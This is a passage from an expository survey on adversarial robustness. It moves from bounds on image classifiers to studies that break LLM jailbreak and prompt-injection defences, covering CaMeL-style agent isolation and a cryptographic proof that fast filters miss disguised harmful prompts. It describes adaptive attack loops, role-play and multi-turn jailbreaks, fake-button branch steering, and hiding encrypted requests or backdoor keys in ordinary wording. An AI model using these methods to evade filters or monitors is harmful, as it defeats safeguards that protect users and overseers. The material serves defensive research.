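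A bound on every classifier also applies to people, and *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) considers what the geometric bounds imply for human vision. People appear to label about 90% of altered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so no correct theorem about every classifier could put the maximum accuracy on those images much lower. This comparison somewhat overstates human robustness, because the images were altered to fool a network, and nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain to design images that fool people more often.

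Larger images are easier to attack, but geometry does not seem to be the main cause. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the best possible robustness unchanged once the permitted change is scaled to match. Ordinary networks still became much easier to fool, so the extra weakness must have come from training. They also compared CIFAR-10 with digits enlarged to about the same number of values. CIFAR-10 was far more vulnerable, which suggests that the complexity of the pictures matters more than the number of pixels.

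Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found the same trend in realistic pictures. Networks, including those with adversarial training and other defences, became easier to fool as resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels. The team did not determine whether the data or the design of the networks was the cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

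### Data, computation and parameters

A robust classifier may exist but still be hard to find. Three groups of results describe what finding one might require, each in a specific mathematical setting.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies how many training examples a robust classifier needs. In its simplest setting, each example has d values, and the two classes have averages θ and −θ, where θ is a vector of length √d. Each value also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4), so no single value reliably indicates the class. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) show that one training example is enough to classify new examples accurately. If an attacker can change every value slightly, the number needed grows roughly as √d, according to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023).

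The difference comes from noise in the learned weights. With one training example, the classifier's weights are mostly noise, but over thousands of values the noise largely averages out. An attacker can prevent this by pushing each value in the direction its noisy weight makes harmful. More examples reduce the noise and leave the attacker less to exploit. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no training method or type of model avoids the need for extra examples in their setting, and they also found a similar gap in experiments on real image datasets. This disadvantage therefore shrinks as the defender collects more data, as it has on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

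Computation might be a harder obstacle. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, first proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find it, given a possibly exponential amount of computing time. They then constructed a task with two classes in which:

- a simple linear rule, which is quick to learn, classifies ordinary examples correctly;
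- a classifier that withstands large changes exists;
- no efficient algorithm of a certain type can learn a classifier that withstands even small changes.

The restriction is to "statistical query" algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data. Many standard training methods can work this way, but some algorithms cannot. A second paper by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), replaces this restriction with a standard cryptographic assumption. Its new task has a classifier that tolerates changes about as large as the examples themselves, but under that assumption no efficient algorithm can learn it.

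Both results concern tasks that theorists constructed to be hard. A defender can avoid a peculiar model but has to solve the task at hand, so the results would matter a great deal if recognising photographs resembled one of these tasks. Nobody has shown that it does, and the steady rise in robust accuracy suggests that at least part of the problem is learnable. Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a task in which adversarial examples exist but attackers with limited computing power rarely find them. Ordinary image classifiers lack this protection, since PGD finds their errors in a few steps.

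The result on parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, is the most general. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models that fit noisy training data very closely, so that they partly memorise it. They asked how smooth such a model can be. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, which is the most a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small constant means that a faint change can't alter the output much. For n training examples with d values each and a model with p parameters, the constant is at least of order

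√(nd/p)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. A model with 50,000 parameters has roughly enough to memorise the labels, but the formula's minimum steepness for that model is about 55 (√3072) times the minimum for a model with 154 million parameters (50,000 × 3,072). So robustness may require thousands of times as many parameters as memorising the labels does, which a well-funded company can afford.

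The theorem requires that the data satisfy an isoperimetric inequality like the Gaussian one, or be a mixture of such data, and that the weights not be enormous. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that, for more general data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough, which would remove the factor of 3,072. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on weights for two-layer networks with common designs, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. With three layers, the limit is necessary. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to models that output a label instead of a number, and finds that they also need on the order of nd parameters.

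All of these results are lower bounds. They show that a small model that memorises noisy data must be steep, but not that a large one will be smooth. Ordinary training can produce a very large network that is still easy to fool.

### Accuracy against robustness

Robust classifiers also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), by Dimitris Tsipras and co-authors, argues that this may be unavoidable because robustness and accuracy depend on different features.

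Suppose an example has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the correct class 95% of the time. It also has 3,000 weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 3,000 identifies the class 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.1 can flip the sign of the weak features' means, which reduces the accuracy of a classifier that averages them to 0.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%, because a shift of 0.1 can't turn +1 into −1. To resist the attack in this example, the defender has to give up nearly five points of ordinary accuracy.

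One reply is that the attack in this example makes the weak features point to the other class, so the classifier's new answer is reasonable for the altered input. Mahloujifar and colleagues noted in 2019 that the trade-off proof defines an adversarial example differently than they do. They count a changed answer as an error only if it is wrong for the altered input. The two definitions agree when small changes never alter the true class, which is usually the case for photographs.

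Another reply is that some of the observed trade-off comes from having too little data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) notes that in some simple models with a weak attacker, the trade-off disappears as the amount of data becomes infinite. The paper also proves that robust self-training, in which a standard model labels extra examples and a robust model learns from them, removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. The trade-off remains in image classification, which is much more complicated.

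*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's error under attack into images it already gets wrong and images it gets right but that lie too close to the boundary with another class. Its training method, TRADES, lets the designer choose how much weight to give each part, and so how to balance accuracy against robustness. TRADES won a 2018 robustness competition with about 2,000 submissions. For photographs, making a classifier more robust does reduce its accuracy today, but no theorem shows that this must remain true.

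### Randomized smoothing

Gaussian geometry can also work in the defender's favour. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, proves a guarantee for a certified defence that works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value.
2. Classify each noisy copy.
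3. Return the most common label.

If the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. The reason is that changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The clouds before and after a small move overlap heavily, so the share of copies with each label can't change much. The worst case is again a half-space, which is why the formula resembles the one for concentration.

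For example, suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and 90% of the copies receive one label and 10% another. Then R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32. An attacker could change a single value by about 82 of its 255 levels without altering the answer. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values equally, the guarantee covers only about 1.5 levels per value. In practice, the computer estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%.

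The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 levels per value corresponds to a length of 1.74, well beyond what the guarantee can cover in practice with this much noise. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be only about 0.95. With σ = 1, the guarantee could cover 1.74 if 96% of copies agreed, but the noise would be as large as the whole range from black to white, and few classifiers could recognise the picture.

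Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that changing the kind of noise doesn't avoid this. If noise is to protect every underlying classifier against per-pixel changes, then for 99% of an image's values its variance must grow in proportion to the number of values, so in large enough images the noise hides the picture. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) likewise finds that no noise added independently to each value scales with dimension much better than Gaussian noise. These limits are structural for smoothing, but they don't apply to certified defences that examine the network's internal calculations instead of treating it as a black box.

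Certified scores also depend heavily on how the test measures a change. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results with a limit on the sum of the changes to all values in an image. The best earlier method it lists certified 69.8% of images for a total change of 0.5, but only 29.2% for a total of 3. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a total of about 96. The paper's own method scores 86.1% and 81.0% on the same two tests, but these figures are less secure than a guarantee for the network itself because the method calculates the effect of the noise with a linear approximation.

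### Which limits apply to photographs

One limit applies to every classifier on every kind of data. If two images from different classes are so similar that an attacker can turn both into the same picture, any label for that picture is wrong for at least one of them. Theorists can calculate how many errors this makes unavoidable in a given dataset. Prescott and colleagues report that Arjun Bhagoji and co-authors did this for several image datasets and found close to zero unavoidable errors when there was a limit on how much the attacker could change each pixel. The calculation misses pictures that are ambiguous on their own, which probably account for most of the unavoidable errors on CIFAR-10.

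The concentration theorems also cover every classifier, but only for data unlike photographs. The computational results apply to specially constructed tasks. The results on data and parameters show how much of each a robust classifier needs, and those needs become easier to meet as data and computing power get cheaper. Shafahi and colleagues called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, no theorem so far explains why the best classifiers stop at 75% accuracy, so most of the gap between them and people still looks temporary.

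## Twelve language-model defences tested again in 2025

Defences for language models have so far fared much like those for image classifiers. In October 2025, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of them, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

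### The defences and the attacks

The twelve defences work in four ways, including prompting, training and filtering. Prompting defences add text to the model's instructions. For example, Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Training defences teach the model to resist examples of known attacks. Filters are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs.

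The last group relies on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspicious text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, Data Sentinel treats this as a sign that it followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an agent (a model that can act through tools such as email) a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the untrusted text probably caused it.

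| Defence | Type | Protects against | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Prompt injection | 95% or more |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Prompt injection | 95% or more |
| RPO | Prompting | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 96% |
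| Protect AI | Filter | Prompt injection | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Prompt injection | over 80% |
| MELON | Secret | Prompt injection | 95% |

The tasks and models differ between rows, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. An attacker who knew how MELON worked reached 95%, but even one who didn't reached 76%. How MELON worked was part of its published design, whereas a cipher's key can stay secret even when the cipher's design is published.

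Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack: gradient methods like those used against image models, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and attacks written by people. All four follow the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring it, keeping the best attempts and revising them. The team adapted these known methods to each defence and spent far more computing power than the designers had. The gradient methods were the least reliable, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can.

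The team tested human attacks in a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and together they beat every challenge. The evolutionary search also attempted 29 of the scenarios. It succeeded on 69% of them, while the participants together succeeded on all 29. The comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run of up to 800 queries. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

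Most individual attempts failed, however. Against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, fewer than 1% of submissions worked. But if each attempt independently had a 0.9% chance of working, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 93% chance of at least one success. A defence that stops most attempts therefore still needs something else to limit how many an attacker can make.

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

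Many designers had tested their defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, files, travel and banking while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. AgentDojo comes with ready-made attacks. The results for Spotlighting show how little a low score against them means:

| Model | Defence | Ready-made attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% |
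| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign | None | 5% | 96% |
| MetaSecAlign | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |

The 1% success rate is mostly due to the model rather than Spotlighting. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama that its designers had already trained to resist injections, and the ready-made attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. The same attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, yet the search succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios. The ready-made attack uses one well-known wording, so a low success rate may show only that the model recognises that wording.

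Spotlighting may have given GPT-5 Mini some protection, since the search succeeded less often when it was used. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget would overcome this protection, but they did not test that.

The study assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not set out to measure cost, but its query counts are informative. Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first working attack. The PIGuard filter raised the median to 46, not counting the scenarios where the search failed. But with PIGuard the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Few companies would accept that loss when the attack still worked 71% of the time.

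An attacker with far fewer resources can also get through. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model six rounds to improve an injection, and told it only how often each version worked, not which defence it faced. On GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with the ready-made attack to 28% with the improved one.

Much of this failure looks temporary because it comes from weak testing and training. Nasr and colleagues note that the training-based defences they broke used weaker or previously collected attacks, whereas the method of Mądry and colleagues updates the attacks as training proceeds.

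### Certificates that do not apply

A proof should be better than a test score, and randomized smoothing provides such a proof for images. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) examined whether the assumptions behind six jailbreak defences hold for attacks that circulate online. They wrote down each defence's assumption and predicted the results they would see if that assumption failed. They then tried 100 jailbreak prompts on six open-weight models. Without a defence, the prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time on average.

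Erase-and-Check has the clearest theorem. It deletes more and more text from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attacker adds a confusing string to the end of a harmful request, and the string is no longer than the most text the defence will delete, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The defence therefore catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches plain requests. But many jailbreaks instead wrap the request in a role-play story, and deleting the end of the story does not uncover a plain request. The average success rate was 13.2%, whether the defence deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

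SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority result. Its guarantee assumes that a few changed characters will break the attack. That is often true of the gibberish strings that automated attacks produce, but an attack written as a story still makes sense with typing errors. The average success rate was 15.2%.

Three other defences failed for similar reasons. A perplexity filter, which looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, never detected an attack because the jailbreaks were fluent English. The other two reword the prompt but keep its meaning, which leaves a role-play jailbreak intact because the attack depends on meaning, not exact wording.

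The sixth defence monitors whole conversations. In the test, attackers spread a harmful request over four messages and succeeded in 2,526 of 6,000 conversations. The monitor raised an alarm in 306 (12%) of those successful attacks. The defence's designers had not specified exactly when it should raise an alarm, so Pratap and colleagues supplied their own rule, which makes this figure weaker evidence about the published defence.

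The audit has other weaknesses. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so most of the evidence on single prompts comes from the other two. For one of those, Microsoft's Phi-4, the jailbreak success rate was 24% without SmoothLLM and 38% with it. The audit attributes the increase to SmoothLLM, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the audit made 30 such comparisons.

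The prompts were also ready-made, so this was an easier test than the one Nasr and colleagues ran. The theorems remain true, but they cover only attackers who limit themselves to short or fragile additions, and nothing forces a real attacker to do that. (The next section covers proofs about what filters cannot do.)

### Whether anyone can measure progress

Pratap and colleagues mainly used another language model to decide which answers were harmful. Rando and colleagues consider this a symptom of a deeper problem. They argue that research on jailbreaks lacks the clear definition of failure, the limit on the attacker and the strong automatic attack that the CIFAR-10 contest had.

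Without a formal definition of "harmful", researchers usually ask a language model to judge. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal, even a useless one. Attackers can also fool judges, and a defence that uses a filter similar to the judge will score well whether or not it works. Prompts also have no natural limit. In image attacks, the limit on pixel changes ensured that an altered picture of a cat still looked like a cat. But a language model should never give instructions for a bomb, whatever the prompt, so every possible prompt counts as a fair attack. Finally, people still find better attacks than programs do, so the failure of an automatic attack doesn't show that the defence is strong. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress, and they urge researchers to study smaller, well-defined problems.

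Rando and colleagues also respond to four alternative views. The first is that the field only looks worse because it has moved from toy problems to real attackers. This is partly right, but the audit shows a danger in the remedy that Rando and colleagues propose, because Erase-and-Check solves a well-defined problem that attackers can avoid.

On the second view, jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless questions. The audit supports their reply, since a DeepSeek model that refused all 100 single prompts complied in 76% of the conversations that spread a request over four messages.

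The third view is that several imperfect safeguards together may be enough. Rando and colleagues accept that layers help but object that outsiders can't properly test a complicated, secret system. That is a good argument against secrecy but a weaker one against layers, since a company can invite outsiders to attack the whole system. (A later section examines Anthropic's deployed classifiers.)

Supporters of the fourth view point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues answer that models have improved against typical attacks but barely in the worst case. The twelve-defence study partly supports both sides, because it found GPT-5 Mini harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro but still insecure. With no added defence, the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, with a median of 13 queries, and against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios, with a median of 58.

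The pessimism is most convincing for jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection usually has a clear test of success, such as whether the agent sent an unauthorised email. So researchers can measure progress against prompt injection if they use adaptive attacks and report the resources those attacks required.

### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that a language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the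 text so far, whoever wrote it. He writes that prompt injection may therefore never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later, in a post about its web-browsing agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes the company as saying that prompt injection, much like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI aims to find attacks early and keep making them harder to carry out.

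These are expert judgements, and neither rests on a theorem. They also leave room for a defence outside the model. David C recommends ordinary software that limits what the system can do, and points to a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. Called CaMeL, it uses two language models and a program that keeps them apart. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send Bob the time of a meeting:

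1. A "privileged" model sees the request but not the channel. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the channel's messages without showing them to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Before sending anything, it checks these labels against a security policy.

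A hidden instruction in the channel can't make the agent delete files or forward private documents, whatever its wording, because those steps aren't in the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Outside data can affect which of the planned branches the program follows, but it can't add new ones. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because their attacks were certain to fail in most of the scenarios they chose.

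The hidden text could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Only the policy can stop that, so protection depends on how well it is written. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL but no policies, and 23.1% with its normal policies. A strict version of CaMeL, which also tracks indirect influences between values, reduced the success rate to 0%. Complete policies are much harder to write for real workplaces than for a test.

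### The cost of CaMeL, and its successors

CaMeL makes agents less useful because the privileged model has to plan without access to the material it is working with. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Two of the filters reduced completion by a quarter to a half on every model, so CaMeL reduced it by at least a quarter on those four.

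Most of these models were small, and stronger ones seem to lose less performance. On a different set of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. If this trend continues, this loss will shrink as models improve.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in the guarantee when agents work together. In their experiment, one CaMeL agent read a database containing a hidden instruction, and a second summarised the result for a third. The third treated the summary as a request from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. They proved that nearly any hierarchy of such agents has this weakness for some user request if one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass results to one another. Their solution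 sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It reduced attack success on their adapted version of AgentDojo from 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL to 0%. Because the attack succeeded only 12.9% of the time even without CaMeL, this result is weaker evidence that the solution works than its design is.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen need plans with many branches, because the privileged model can't know in advance what will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that an attacker can use a fake button to steer the agent into a harmful branch already in its plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds limits on what each branch may do, including permissions that expire when the agent moves to another branch. The CaMeLoT system of Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole plan before it runs. It can reject,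 for example, a plan that disconnects a computer from the network without prior approval, but it may also block some safe plans.

For an agent that reads strangers' text and can act freely on it, the defender's disadvantage looks structural, although nobody has proved that it is. CaMeL removes much of the disadvantage by separating the agent's plan from the text it reads, with drawbacks that better models and policies may reduce. But some requests don't allow that separation. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The agent can't plan the work without reading the list, so anyone who can edit the list can give the agent orders. With no defence, the ready-made attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on such requests, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified exactly what to do.

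## The proof that a weaker filter cannot catch every harmful prompt

Attackers got past all four filters in the 2025 tests, but those results could not show whether a better filter would have stopped them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that a filter much faster than the model it protects cannot catch every harmful prompt to every model.

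Their setting has four parties:

- The model will answer some harmful requests if they reach it.
- The filter reads each prompt first, and either blocks it or passes it on. Its designer may send the model test prompts but cannot look inside it.
- Innocent users send harmless prompts. The proof represents them by a text-generating program whose prompts vary a great deal.
- The attacker wants a harmful answer and has much less computing power than the model.

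The filter must let nearly all innocent prompts through, because otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that obeys harmful requests disguised so that no filter much faster than the model can tell them from innocent prompts. If such a filter blocks 1% of innocent prompts, it would block only about 1% of the disguised harmful ones.

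### A time-lock puzzle in numbers

The disguise depends on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the classic design, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner published in 1996, the maker multiplies two secret primes p and q to get N, picks a random number r, and gives the solver N and r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod N

Here "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The solver has to start with r and square the result repeatedly, t times in all, but the maker can use p and q to replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

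For example, if p is 7 and q is 11, then N is 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60. A solver who starts from 2 and squares ten times modulo 77 gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker works out that 2^10, or 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculates 2^4 = 16.

With a 2,048-bit N, the maker's exponent has at most 2,048 bits, so the shortcut takes about 3,000 multiplications. If t is 2^30, the solver needs about 1.07 billion squarings, roughly 350,000 times as many steps. At a million steps a second, the maker finishes in three milliseconds and the solver in 18 minutes. A filter with one second per prompt would complete less than 0.1% of the squarings, and extra processors would not speed it up.

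### Hiding a request in ordinary text

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. Anyone who solves the puzzle can read the request, so the attacker and the model don't have to share a secret. But a filter could easily block a prompt full of random-looking digits, so Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle and the encrypted request in the wording of an ordinary prompt.

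Programs that generate text choose each word partly at random. Suppose four next words are equally likely and the program uses two random bits to pick one. Anyone with the same program can work out the two bits from the chosen word. A long text therefore carries a long string of bits, and the attacker can replace the random bits with the puzzle and the encrypted request. When some words are more likely than others, several bit patterns can lead to the same word. The method then carries the choice among those patterns forward to the next word, so the reader can still recover every bit.

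The model in the proof handles every prompt in the same way:

1. It works back from the wording to the bits.
2. It treats the bits as a puzzle and an encrypted request, and does the t squarings.
3. It tries to decrypt the request. If the result is a harmful request, it answers that. Otherwise, it answers the visible prompt as usual.

None of this is secret, so the filter can carry out the first step too. But it then has a string of bits that it can't tell from random ones without doing the squarings. (A product of two primes isn't quite random, so the attacker scrambles N, and the model tries every N that fits the scrambled version.)

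The prompt also has to be long, because with a 2,048-bit N, the numbers r and N alone take up about 4,096 bits. If ordinary English carries roughly five bits per word, encoding them takes more than 800 words. This is why the theorem requires innocent prompts to vary so much. The theorem does not rule out a good filter for short questions.

### Which models and filters the theorem covers

The theorem shows that some model defeats every filter that runs much faster than the model does, and Ball and colleagues designed that model to look for puzzles in its prompts. This is narrower than the description in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), which says the result holds for any system that relies on filters. An ordinary chatbot isn't built to turn a prompt's wording into bits and square a number a billion times, so the disguised request would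 have no effect on it. A company that trains its own model can avoid building one that processes prompts this way.

Ball and colleagues reply that the people who run the filter may not have built the model. A regulator might have to filter a company's model without seeing inside it, and so would need a filter that works on any model. This is a strong reply, because the model in the proof behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts, so ordinary testing would probably not expose it. A later version of the work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that government auditors should have access to a model's internals.

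They also point out that weaknesses that seemed contrived have turned out to be real before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million by exploiting one such flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers inspired by the theorem later found that the difference in computing power between filters and models also matters in deployed products.

The theorem requires a very large gap in speed. It covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some fixed ε below 1. As a rough guide, if ε were 1/2 and t were 2^30, the filter could take about 2^15 steps, or 33,000. A filter with a tenth or even a thousandth of the model's computing power might therefore fall outside the theorem. Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, but their proof does not establish that.

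They ask why anyone would still use the untrusted model if a trusted filter did match it. This is an objection to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors to use a trustworthy "Scientist AI" as a guardrail for riskier systems. One answer is that models with equal computing power can have different skills. A large model trained only to judge prompts might be useless for writing software.

The theorem also does not cover a monitor that reads the model's internal calculations as it works. Access to the weights would not make the squarings any faster, but once the model has done them, the decoded request is somewhere inside it, and even a small monitor might find it there. (The next section covers classifiers in use.)

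Finally, the proof depends on the puzzle being hard. The 2025 proof uses the squaring puzzle, which would not be hard if the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 make factoring feasible. Cryptographers have built other time-lock puzzles from a version of learning with errors, and these would remain hard even if factoring were feasible. In 2025, Ball and colleagues left open whether any time-lock puzzle would work in the proof. Their 2026 version states the theorem for time-lock puzzles in general, with the further assumption that one-way functions exist.

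A good hash function, which scrambles data irreversibly, is probably not enough to build a time-lock puzzle. Ananth and Lin (2026) note in *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* that such puzzles are impossible in a standard model where an idealised hash function is the only cryptographic tool. They get round this by making the puzzle a quantum state, which a user cannot send to a chatbot as text.

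### Versions with keys, and filters that rewrite prompts

A filter does even worse if the attacker has a key that works with the model:

| Version | What the attacker needs | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzle | No key | The puzzle takes many steps in sequence | Those much faster than the model |
| Secret key | A key that the model also holds | One-way functions exist | All efficient filters |
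| Public key | A published key whose private half the model holds | Public-key encryption is secure | All efficient filters |

If the model holds a decryption key, the attacker doesn't need a puzzle. They encrypt the request and hide the result in the wording as before, and the model decrypts it at once. An efficient filter without the key fails even if it has more computing power than the model. For a single hidden request, the secret-key version needs no unproved assumption, because a random key as long as the message gives perfect secrecy. But someone has to put the key in the model, which makes this a kind of backdoor. A developer who controls training is much better placed to prevent that than an outsider who receives the finished model.

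Some filters rewrite a prompt instead of blocking it, which could destroy a message that depends on exact wording. Ball and colleagues prove that such a filter fails if there is a watermark that survives the same kind of rewriting. The attacker puts the watermark in the prompt, and the model gives a harmful answer whenever it detects it. In the formal theorem, the attacker and the model again share a secret key. A watermark that survived all paraphrasing would therefore be good for identifying AI-written text but bad for filters that paraphrase. (A later section examines whether such watermarks are possible.)

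### Output filters and hidden harm

A disguised request for bomb instructions still fails if a second filter detects the instructions in the answer. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so their theorem about output filters concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers.

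In the proof, a "harmfulness oracle" gives each answer a harm score, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. The model hides a time-lock puzzle in the wording of its answer. The oracle solves the puzzle and bases the score on the message inside. Because the model only has to make the puzzle, not solve it, the puzzle can be too hard for any efficient filter, even one that runs longer than the model.

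The proof uses an unusual notion of harm, in which an answer that looks like a harmless poem counts as harmful because it hides a message that would take an enormous calculation to extract. The definition of harm is also chosen together with the model, so the proof shows that some kind of harm can escape every efficient filter, but not that any particular kind will. The result is most relevant when the user is willing to do more work than the filter. With an easier puzzle, a patient user could extract the message while a fast filter could not.

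In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) recast the theorem in terms of a cryptographic security game. An attacker with stated powers wins the game by getting an unacceptable result from the system. They divide the system into a "creative" model that proposes answers and a "boring" one that accepts or rejects them. A rule determines which results are acceptable, but nobody has to be able to compute it.

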